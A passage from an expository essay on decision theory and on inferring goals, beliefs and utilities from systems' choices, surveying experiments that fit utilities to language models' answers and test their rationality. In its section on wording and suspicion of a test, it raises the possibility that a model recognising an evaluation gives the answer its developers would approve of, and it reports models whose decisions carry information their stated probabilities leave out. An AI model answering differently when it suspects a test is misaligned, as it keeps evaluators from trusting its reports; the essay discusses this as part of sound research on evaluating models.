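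We can add a fourth state in which the bets on red and on "green or blue" win and the other two lose. If she gives 0.33 to each colour and 0.01 to the extra state, her chances of winning are 0.34 with red, 0.33 with green, 0.67 with "green or blue" and 0.66 with "red or blue". She now maximizes expected utility. No draw from the urn corresponds to the extra state, but she might have misunderstood the game, and its probability can be as small as we like.

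Grabiszewski proves that this always works for a finite set of acts if the ranking is complete and transitive, includes constant acts, and places each act strictly between its best and worst possible consequences (or level with them when they are equally good). He treats a state as a list of what every act would yield, then chooses probabilities that give each act the required expected utility. Only a few patterns of preference violate the condition on where acts rank. For example, a tourist may prefer Hawaii, where her holiday might be good or bad, to Georgia, where it would certainly be good, because she wants to find out what Hawaii is like.

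Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) conclude in *Constructive Decision Theory* that an expected-utility representation has little empirical content in itself, and that the content comes from what the states and outcomes mean. Their own theory starts with choices among simple programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, else do nothing". If the agent's preferences among programs satisfy certain axioms, the theory constructs states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from them. The tests in the programs keep this construction close to the agent's own description of the problem. The theory can represent an agent that treats two descriptions of the same event differently, without imposing the observer's states on the agent.

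Grabiszewski proposes a larger experiment, in which the observer also offers the woman bets on the extra state. If she is indifferent between all of these bets, and between all bets on any other state that could reconcile her choices with expected utility, then her choices do refute the theory.

### What gives an attribution content?

The same approach rules out the discomfort description of the thermostat if we insist that its beliefs match the real wiring. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, usually makes a similar assumption by taking the environment as known. We can also rewire the switch to run a cooler and watch what happens. A person who wanted a comfortable room would soon notice the change and use the switch differently, but the thermostat would keep turning it on in the cold. To keep the comfort description, we would have to add that no reading could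 ever change the thermostat's belief about the heater.

Simplicity counts against the obedience description. It contains a complete copy of the system's rule, so it is no shorter than the rule, and it predicts nothing that the rule doesn't. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a description would often be useful, but their framework provides no way to rank the descriptions that fit. They suspect that limits on a system's memory and computation will help explain why some descriptions are more natural than others.

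A good attribution should predict what the system will do in new situations, but such prediction may be impossible even when the observer knows the system's goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is good results, and it correctly predicts that the first treatment works for 60% of its current patients and the second for 40%, so it chooses the first.

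The hospital then extends the system to patients whose blood pressure is fixed by another drug. One set of causal beliefs that fits everything observed implies that the first treatment will work for 80% of these patients and the second for 20%. Another set fits equally well but implies 40% and 80%, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in the new setting, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer is more likely to be able to rule out decisions when the new condition was already common in the old setting.

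An observer can learn more from a system that pursues many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show how to recover an agent's model of its environment from its policy, if the agent can achieve a wide range of goals that take several steps. For example, the observer might tell a robot to press a lever 50 times, but first to choose whether it will succeed if a light comes on more than 20 times or if it comes on at most 20 times. A competent robot chooses the likelier outcome. By changing the number 20 until the robot's choice switches, the observer can estimate how often the robot expects the light to come on, much as an interviewer does with matching probabilities.

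If P is the true probability of a transition from one state to another, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent does only half as well as it could, the limit rises to about 0.14. The result doesn't require the agent to satisfy Savage's axioms, but the environment must be finite, stable and fully visible to it. It also fails for agents that pursue only immediate results, because nothing can be learned about their expectations from their policies.

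An outsider can extract this model from the policy, but that doesn't show whether anything inside the agent resembles it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that "world model" is still an ambiguous term, and that we can view even a policy as implicitly containing one.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition from MacDermott and colleagues (2024). Under this definition, a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "this decision optimizes the goal" predicts it well. A mouse that turns towards the cheese at every junction of a maze scores highest, and one that turns at random scores lowest.

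Rajcic and Søgaard object that if there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a mouse that is searching for cheese gets the same score as one that isn't. The score also depends on how finely we describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, just as a tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This seems right, but the fit can still be informative if the observer fixes the model before seeing the behaviour.

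A system may also fail because it lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full capability − random score).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model averages 16.5 cm, and its accuracy on a separate measuring task implies it could average 17.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6.

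Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first stage of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only a little. Current models are much more capable, so these scores are weak evidence about them. The scores also measure only how fully a model pursues an assigned goal, not whether it has other goals.

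Evidence from inside a system can help separate mistaken beliefs from weak goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require the observer to assign beliefs to the system's physical states. These beliefs must update according to Bayes' theorem as the states change, and the system's actions must be optimal given its beliefs.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest, and rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. But when a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were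 towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. About 70–75% of the squares in the reconstructed grids were correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The model may often have been pursuing the goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid.

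This is much better evidence than an environment invented to fit the behaviour, because Arghal and colleagues trained the probe on the real layout of the grids, not on the model's moves. Some of the 58% must be coincidence, though, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. When the researchers altered the model's activity at the places where the probe read it, one layer at a time, the model's moves did not change. Only changes across all layers at once had an effect, and only at certain points in the text.

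### Will capable agents satisfy the axioms?

According to a well-known argument in AI safety, we can predict the form of an advanced system's preferences before we observe it. Proponents, who often refer to "coherence theorems", claim that if an agent can't be represented as maximizing expected utility, someone can lead it into a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. They conclude that capable agents will avoid such losses and so will act as expected-utility maximizers.

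The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker start from axioms about preferences and are not about losses. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated policies, which do worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

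Defenders of the argument can reply that every theorem has assumptions, and that separate "money-pump" arguments support the axioms. For example, an agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C might pay a dollar for each swap and end up with the option it started with, three dollars poorer. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson claims in *Money-Pump Arguments* to have compelling arguments of this kind for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but not for Continuity.

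The dispute is mostly about Completeness. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because if "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both of the others, and pepperoni and mushroom would be equally good. Such a person might swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, ending up with a pizza she likes less than the one she started with.

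Thornley replies that she can avoid this by never choosing an option that she ranks below one she has already turned down. For example, she would refuse mushroom after giving up pepperoni. This rule never requires her to choose against her preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a similar rule and proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can use it to avoid dominated plans, even under uncertainty.

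A critic might answer that the agent's preferences become complete in practice, because each arbitrary choice restricts what it may do later. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* compares the agent to a mule that is hungry and thirsty and can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but it could equally well have gone to the water. When unexpected options appear, the agent's earlier choices may settle some comparisons, but the number of options that can't be ranked against one another limits how many they can settle.

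An observer who sees only one run can't distinguish this mule from one that prefers hay. Even many runs wouldn't help if the system always broke ties in the same way. McGregor and colleagues' result implies that a deterministic agent with incomplete preferences is also uniquely optimal for some environment. Even the agent that pays to go round in a circle maximizes utility if we count "having made these three swaps" as part of the outcome. So Thornley's objection matters only if we first fix what counts as an outcome, such as the pizza and the money. If we do, we could learn something about capable agents from the argument from exploitation if it worked, but its case for Completeness is weak.

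*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, an online essay, suggests that expected-utility maximization may be only one of several stable forms a mind can take. An economy, for example, can become more capable without satisfying the Independence axiom. People who care most about a possible flood spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence over what the economy produces if no flood comes. One commenter replied that systems that care only about the distant future will have more effect on it than systems that also care about other things. This is a reason to expect such goals to spread, but it doesn't show that the systems pursuing them must satisfy every axiom.

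### Systems that model themselves

In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the attributed environment specifies what would follow each action but assigns no probabilities to the actions themselves. The framework therefore lacks richness, as Savage's does. This matters when a system's expectations about its own behaviour affect what it does. For example, an AI agent might decline to begin a long research task. If finishing would add 10 to its utility and starting would subtract 3 whether or not it finishes, it should start only if it thinks it is more than 30% likely to finish.

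If an agent refuses a task because it expects to lose track halfway, an observer who can't represent the agent's beliefs about whether it will finish must attribute the refusal to the difficulty of the task or to a lack of interest in the result. In Jeffrey's framework, "I finish the task" has a probability like any other proposition. The observer can ask the agent how likely it thinks it is to finish, then compare the answer with its record. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses an extension of Jeffrey's averaging formula to evaluate plans, and its results cover cases in which the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

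Austerity would rule out the obedience description for a system that knew its own rule. The description depends on what would happen if the system broke the rule, and a system certain it never would couldn't rank propositions about breaking it. The same certainty would also undermine better descriptions. A system that is sure it will turn the heater on can't rank leaving it off, like the twin who has firmly decided to be nice. An observer therefore needs evidence from before the system settled on an action.

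That evidence may sometimes be available. Arghal and colleagues found that a probe could predict GPT-OSS-20B's first move from its internal activity 41.5% of the time before it began to reason and 66.5% afterwards. The model may often not have settled on a move before reasoning, or the probe may have missed information that was already there. In either case, the probe's success rate measures how well an outsider can predict the model's moves, not necessarily the probabilities the model itself would give them.

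## What do experiments on language models' choices show?

An observer can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, each in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. In most experiments, he describes two outcomes and makes the model pick one. He then fits a utility to each outcome and checks how well these utilities predict answers he left out of the fit. The predictions are usually good. It is harder to show that the utilities affect anything else the model does, or to separate them from its beliefs. None of these experiments tested the strongest current models, so the results may not hold for them.

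### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt presented two of these as observations about the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer A or B. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they put the outcomes in both orders.

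Models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies around an average from one answer to the next. In their version, which statisticians call Thurstonian, the variation follows a bell curve. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

P(the model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

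where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best matched the observed answers.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out answers better for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1%. The utilities also predicted some free-text answers. When the researchers asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

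### Jeffrey's questions, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory

Researchers ask the model which of two propositions, such as "You receive a kayak", it would rather have true. This question fits Jeffrey's framework much better than Savage's, because the model isn't choosing an act and its answer doesn't bring about either outcome. But researchers usually analyse the answers with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, in which each outcome has a fixed utility and the experimenter states the probabilities.

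The interpretation of the most alarming result in *Utility Engineering* depends on the choice of theory. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve of the form a · ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, and used the curves to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o appeared willing to give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the utilities are fixed values, this is a large bias. In Jeffrey's framework they are desirabilities, which also depend on what the model infers from each option, such as how many other people were in danger. The experimenter could reduce this ambiguity by specifying that everything else is the same in both cases.

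To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as models got larger.

The researchers also used "implicit lotteries", which don't state any probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the average utility of victories by individual Democratic candidates. Under Jeffrey's averaging formula the two should be equal, since a Democrat wins if and only if one of the Democratic candidates does. The gap between them tended to be smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −0.68).

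The result supports Jeffrey's theory, but it tests the formula together with the probabilities the experimenter used. Suppose a model values a win by candidate X at 1, a win by candidate Y at 0, and "X or Y wins" at 0.6. These values satisfy the averaging axiom whatever the model believes, because 0.6 lies between 0 and 1, but they satisfy the formula only if the model thinks X has a 60% chance of winning given that one of the two wins. If a model's values don't fit the formula, the experimenter may have used the wrong probabilities.

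Another experiment suggests that the models' utility for an outcome reflects their beliefs about what it leads to. Mazeika and colleagues described situations in which a starting state makes a good or bad ending more likely, and found that larger models valued each starting state roughly in line with the endings it led to. The fit became much worse when the researchers replaced realistic chances with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. We would expect this if the models' utility for working hard already reflected their own view of its effects.

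### Option order, wording and suspicion of a test

In close comparisons, some models give the same letter regardless of which outcome it labels. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict held-out answers better. They conclude that a model uses a fixed letter to express indifference.

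That may be right, but a model that can't rank the outcomes could respond in the same way, since the prompt doesn't let it say so. As with the donor comparing literacy and longer lives, a small improvement would help tell the two apart. If the experimenter adds $10 to one outcome and the model keeps answering A, it probably has a gap in its preferences.

The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended little on how the question was asked. They were highly correlated across seven languages, different phrasings and option labels, and prompts with typing errors. They also stayed stable when the question followed long extracts from software projects.

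These experiments don't show whether a model would choose the same way if it thought the choice was real. One sample prompt asks whether the model would rather save a child from a terminal illness or save OpenAI's model weights from deletion. This looks like a test whatever language it is written in. A model that recognises the test may give the answer its developers would approve of, and that answer could be just as stable as a sincere one. An experimenter could look for this by building the same trade-off into ordinary work, such as dividing a charity's budget, and checking whether the model's choices change.

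### Do models obey the axioms?

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with questionnaires on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models followed the axioms more often when they could reason in writing before answering.

The researchers then studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in more detail. With reasoning switched on, and given a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected payoff, so it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $5. But when a prompt told it to simulate fear, it refused almost every gamble. An observer measuring its attitude to risk would get very different results depending on the instructions it was given first.

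Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one that depended on an unknown mix. This choice alone doesn't violate Savage's axioms, because the model may assign the second bet a less than 50% chance of winning. The model would violate them if it also preferred the known chance when the winning and losing parts of the mix were swapped, as in Ellsberg's urn.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, July 2026) reports tests of twelve models that answered without reasoning first. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) and asked the model to pick one by answering "A" or "B". A language model chooses each word or part of a word by giving every candidate a score. Buchanan and Foster read the scores for the two letters directly in the seven open models. For the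 five proprietary models, they estimated the probability of each letter mainly from repeated answers.

All twelve models favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk. Most were also close to perfectly transitive. They did much worse on two other tests, as these five models illustrate (1 is a perfect score):

| Model | Transitivity | Treats identical options alike | Ignores an added inferior option |
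|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

The third column shows what happened when both letters stood for the same portfolio. A score of 0.2 would mean that the model gave one letter 90% of the time. A bias toward one letter does no financial harm when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide the choice when they are close. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from most of their other tests by presenting each pair in both orders.

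The last column measures how far the odds between two portfolios change when the experimenter adds a third that is worse than both. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change. The axioms of expected utility don't constrain these odds, and a model's ranking can stay the same when they change. But if adding an inferior option can triple the odds, they are a poor measure of how strongly the model prefers one portfolio to the other. This casts more doubt on the sizes of utilities fitted to choice frequencies than on the rankings.

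Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail basic requirements of rationality, but Buchanan and Foster's models did well on transitivity without reasoning. The tasks may explain the difference, since comparing two pairs of numbers is easier than staying consistent across varied questions.

Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's aversion to risk. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value μ − β(σ² + μ²), where a larger β means more aversion. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30, and another an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10. With a β of 0.003, as for Qwen3 (14B), their values are 7 and about 4.6, so the model should choose the riskier portfolio. With a β of 0.011, as for Ministral 3 (8B), the values are −1 and about 3.6, so the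 model should choose the safer one.

All twelve models had a positive β. This indicates risk aversion only if the models believed the stated figures. A model that suspected that high advertised returns were exaggerated would also avoid the riskier portfolios, like the patient who doubts the odds the interviewer gives her for an operation.

### Do preferred outcomes lead to better work?

If fitted utilities describe what motivates a model, the model should put more effort into work that leads to outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

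They first fitted utilities the same way as Mazeika and colleagues, using outcomes about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Some of this success may reflect a preference for saving more lives, because many of the outcomes included numbers. But accuracy was still 92.1% for the policies, which didn't include numbers.

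Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each task, Zhou and Ackerman compared a version written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which version was better, without seeing the outcomes.

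Across 8,400 pairs, the work tied to the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible but a large one is very unlikely. No model showed a reliable improvement on any of the four tasks. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Change to the prompt | How often that version won |
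|---|---|
| Funding a preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funding a harmful cause instead of naming no cause | 40.5% |

The judges tended to favour longer texts, and urging the models to do their best made their incident reports about 66 words longer on average. The 76.8% figure may therefore partly reflect the judges' preference for length, but it still shows that the models could produce work the judges preferred.

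An expected-utility maximizer wouldn't necessarily work harder for a better prize. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5. This adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to expected utility if the prize has a utility of 10, and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if it has a utility of 1. If the effort itself lowers utility by 1, the agent should make it only for the larger prize. But if the effort doesn't lower utility, the agent should do its best for both prizes, and its work will be equally good in each case.

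Zhou and Ackerman have evidence against this explanation. Urging the models to do their best improved their work, which wouldn't have happened if they had already been doing so. The prospect of a preferred outcome didn't improve their work over the ordinary prompt that the researchers used as the baseline for the effort test. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated prize.

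It is harder to rule out that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. A model that thinks the competition is fictional has no reason to work harder for any prize. The effect of harmful causes shows that the models didn't ignore the text about funding, but a model may be trained to avoid helping harmful causes even when it doubts they are real. An experimenter could ask the models how likely the sponsor is to pay, and repeat the test with real prizes.

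Broome's two senses of "prefer" may also help explain this result. A model that says which state of the world it prefers may be reporting which news is better without being disposed to do anything about it. But the distinction doesn't fully explain the result, because a Jeffrey-style agent that believed its essay could save lives would find "I write an excellent essay" more desirable for that reason.

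Despite this result, fitted utilities may still predict some behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals to help, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Fitted utilities may thus predict what a model recommends better than how well it performs tasks.

### Can choices separate a model's beliefs from its utilities?

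Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studied what an observer can learn from choices between uncertain options. His model gives each option an expected utility V and assumes that

P(choosing option r) = exp(α · V(r)) / Σⱼ exp(α · V(j)),

where the sum runs over the available options. The number α measures how sensitive the agent is to expected utility. For two options worth 0.6 and 0.4, an agent with α = 0 picks the better one half the time, one with α = 5 picks it about 73% of the time, and one with α = 20 about 98% of the time.

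In simulations, Helzner could recover α reasonably well, but not the beliefs and utilities behind V. Suppose an option can lead to a bad, middling or good result, with utilities 0, v and 1. If the agent gives these results probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and v is 0.4, the option is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and v is 0.6, it is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5. The same value therefore fits both an agent that expects better results and one that minds a middling result less. Comparing many options slowly rules out some combinations of probabilities and utilities.

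Lotteries with stated probabilities should help identify an agent's utilities, because the agent's own beliefs don't affect the lotteries' value. Helzner proves that enough varied lotteries determine the utilities in principle. In practice, replacing half of 50 uncertain choices with choices between lotteries narrowed the range of plausible utilities by only about 0.8%. Increasing the number of uncertain choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27%. A realistic number of choices may therefore reveal very little about an agent's utilities, even when choices provably determine them.

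Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two tasks: choosing between insurance claims to investigate and choosing between Ellsberg-style bets. He varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The estimates of α showed a clear pattern across temperatures in two of the four combinations of model and task, and were inconclusive in the other two. The estimates don't rank the models by rationality, because α depends on the task and on the assumption that the agent compares options by expected utility.

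A language model can answer far more questions than a person, but repeating the same ones may not help. In the insurance task, the beliefs depended on 64 unknown numbers, while 30 claims give at most 29 independent differences in expected utility, so no number of choices among those claims could determine the beliefs. The observer needs new claims or another kind of evidence, such as the model's stated beliefs.

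### Do a model's stated beliefs match its decisions?

The probability a model states might have nothing to do with how it decides. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave a model information about a patient and asked how likely the patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same information and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The researchers also knew whether the patient had the condition.

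If a model's stated probability reflects all the information about the patient's condition that the model uses to make its decision, then once we know that probability, the decision shouldn't help us predict whether the patient has the condition. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% for every patient in a group and diagnoses the condition in a third of them. Half of the patients it diagnoses have the condition, compared with only 20% of the rest. The model's decisions then use information about the patients' condition that its stated probabilities leave out.

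The test works without any knowledge of the model's utilities. If x is the information about the patient and θ is whether the patient has the condition, the expected utility of action a is

Σ P(θ | x) · u(a, θ),

summed over both possibilities for θ. The information x affects this sum only through the probability P(θ | x). Two patients with the same probability therefore give the model the same reasons to act, whether it fears missed diagnoses or false alarms. Yamin and colleagues allow for some randomness in the model's choices, and for utilities that depend on the patient's condition. They don't let utility depend directly on x, since the observer could then explain any behaviour by saying that the model valued doing exactly what it did.

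They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The strict statistical test found extra information in the decisions in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how much, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together:

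| Model | Average reduction in prediction error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The extra information was modest for every model except Llama 4 Scout. Rounding might account for some of it. A model that outputs "30%" for two patients, when its decisions reflect 27% for one and 33% for the other, would fail the test without misleading anyone.

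A second test checks whether decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. It is necessary because a model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the first test. Decisions clearly moved in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests is indistinguishable, on the evidence they collect, from some agent that sincerely holds the stated beliefs. But the model's real beliefs might differ from those it states. A model that always reported half its real probability would also pass, because its reports would still separate the same patients and rank them in the same order. An observer would need to know something about the model's utilities to detect the distortion, because different beliefs combined with different values can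 produce the same decisions, as with the two farmers.

A model's stated probabilities should also be consistent with one another. Suppose a model estimates that half the patients of a certain kind are over 50, and gives the condition a probability of 0.4 for those over 50 and 0.2 for the rest. It should then give 0.3 for a patient of that kind whose age isn't given. Models often violated this rule, including some whose decisions matched their stated probabilities fairly well.

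### How to test averaging and beliefs about acts

Most of these experiments rely on stated odds or on uncertain events outside the model's control. They provide little evidence about whether models rank "A or B" between A and B, or what probabilities models assign to their own acts. An experimenter could study both with the same basic method.

To test averaging, he would choose pairs of incompatible outcomes that the model ranks reliably, such as "the city's only new museum is about dinosaurs" (A) and "the city's only new museum is about stamps" (B). If the model prefers A, he would ask it to compare "A or B" with A and with B, varying the order of the options and the order of A and B within "A or B". A model that consistently ranked "A or B" below B would violate averaging.

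The experimenter would also have to check whether the odd wording was responsible, as Mislavsky and Simonsohn did with their locked box. For example, he could compare A with "the museum is about dinosaurs and opens on a weekday, or it is about dinosaurs and opens at a weekend". If the model ranked this far below A, the wording would be the likely cause.

He could then test impartiality by asking the parcel questions twice, once with a lost parcel as the third possibility and once with a refund, and checking whether both sets of answers imply that the same day is more likely.

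To study beliefs about acts, an experimenter could start with the agent that declines a long research task because it doubts that it will finish. One copy of the model would estimate its chance of finishing each of many tasks, a second would decide whether to start each one, and a third would attempt them all. Yamin and colleagues' method would then show whether the stated chance of finishing contains what the model knows when it decides whether to start. Even philosophers who reject probabilities for the options an agent is choosing between can accept this kind of belief, because finishing lies in the future.

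The twins' game could test the disputed kind, with two copies of a model as the twins. Suppose the model thinks the other copy has a 0.9 chance of being nice if the model itself is nice, and a 0.3 chance if the model is nasty. If the model gives itself a 0.75 chance of being nice, then its overall probability that the other copy will be nice must be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The experimenter could ask for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compare them with what many copies do.

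The experimenter could test whether such beliefs affect the choice by replacing the other copy with an unrelated player who is also nice 75% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, a selfish evidential reasoner values being nice to its copy at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and being nasty at 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.8, so it is nice. With the unrelated player, it values being nice at 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 and being nasty at 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.5, so it is nasty. A selfish causal reasoner is nasty to both. A model might also be nicer to its copy because it cares more about the copy than about the unrelated player, so the experimenter should also run the earlier altruism test, in which the partner makes no decision, with each partner.

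## What should a system that learns human values assume?

In value learning, the AI system is the observer and people are the agents. Developers use it when they can't write down what they want, such as how a robot should clean a table or scramble an egg. A system that guesses wrong about someone's beliefs will act on its mistake, whereas an economist would only misdescribe the person.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

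Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the learner models a person who is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A state here is her current situation, which her actions can change, unlike a state in Savage's theory. She wants the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Since people don't always do the same thing in the same situation, the usual model gives action a the probability

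π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking a and then carrying on, σ measures randomness, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. Google has fitted a model of this kind, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million trips on Google Maps, and the routes it recommended were 16–24% better by the company's measure.

Users of this method seldom discuss its choice of framework. It assigns rewards to situations and actions regardless of what the person believes, much as Savage assigns utilities to consequences. The learning system usually assumes that the person knows the true transition probabilities and chooses according to the formula above.

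Even if all this is true, her behaviour doesn't determine the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. Rawat and Rust give another reward that fits any behaviour perfectly, the logarithm of the action's probability, π(a | s). If a commuter drives home through the park on 80% of days and by the main road on 20%, the park gets a reward of log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and the main road gets log 0.2 ≈ −1.61. This reward only restates what she does, like the "obedience" description of the thermostat.

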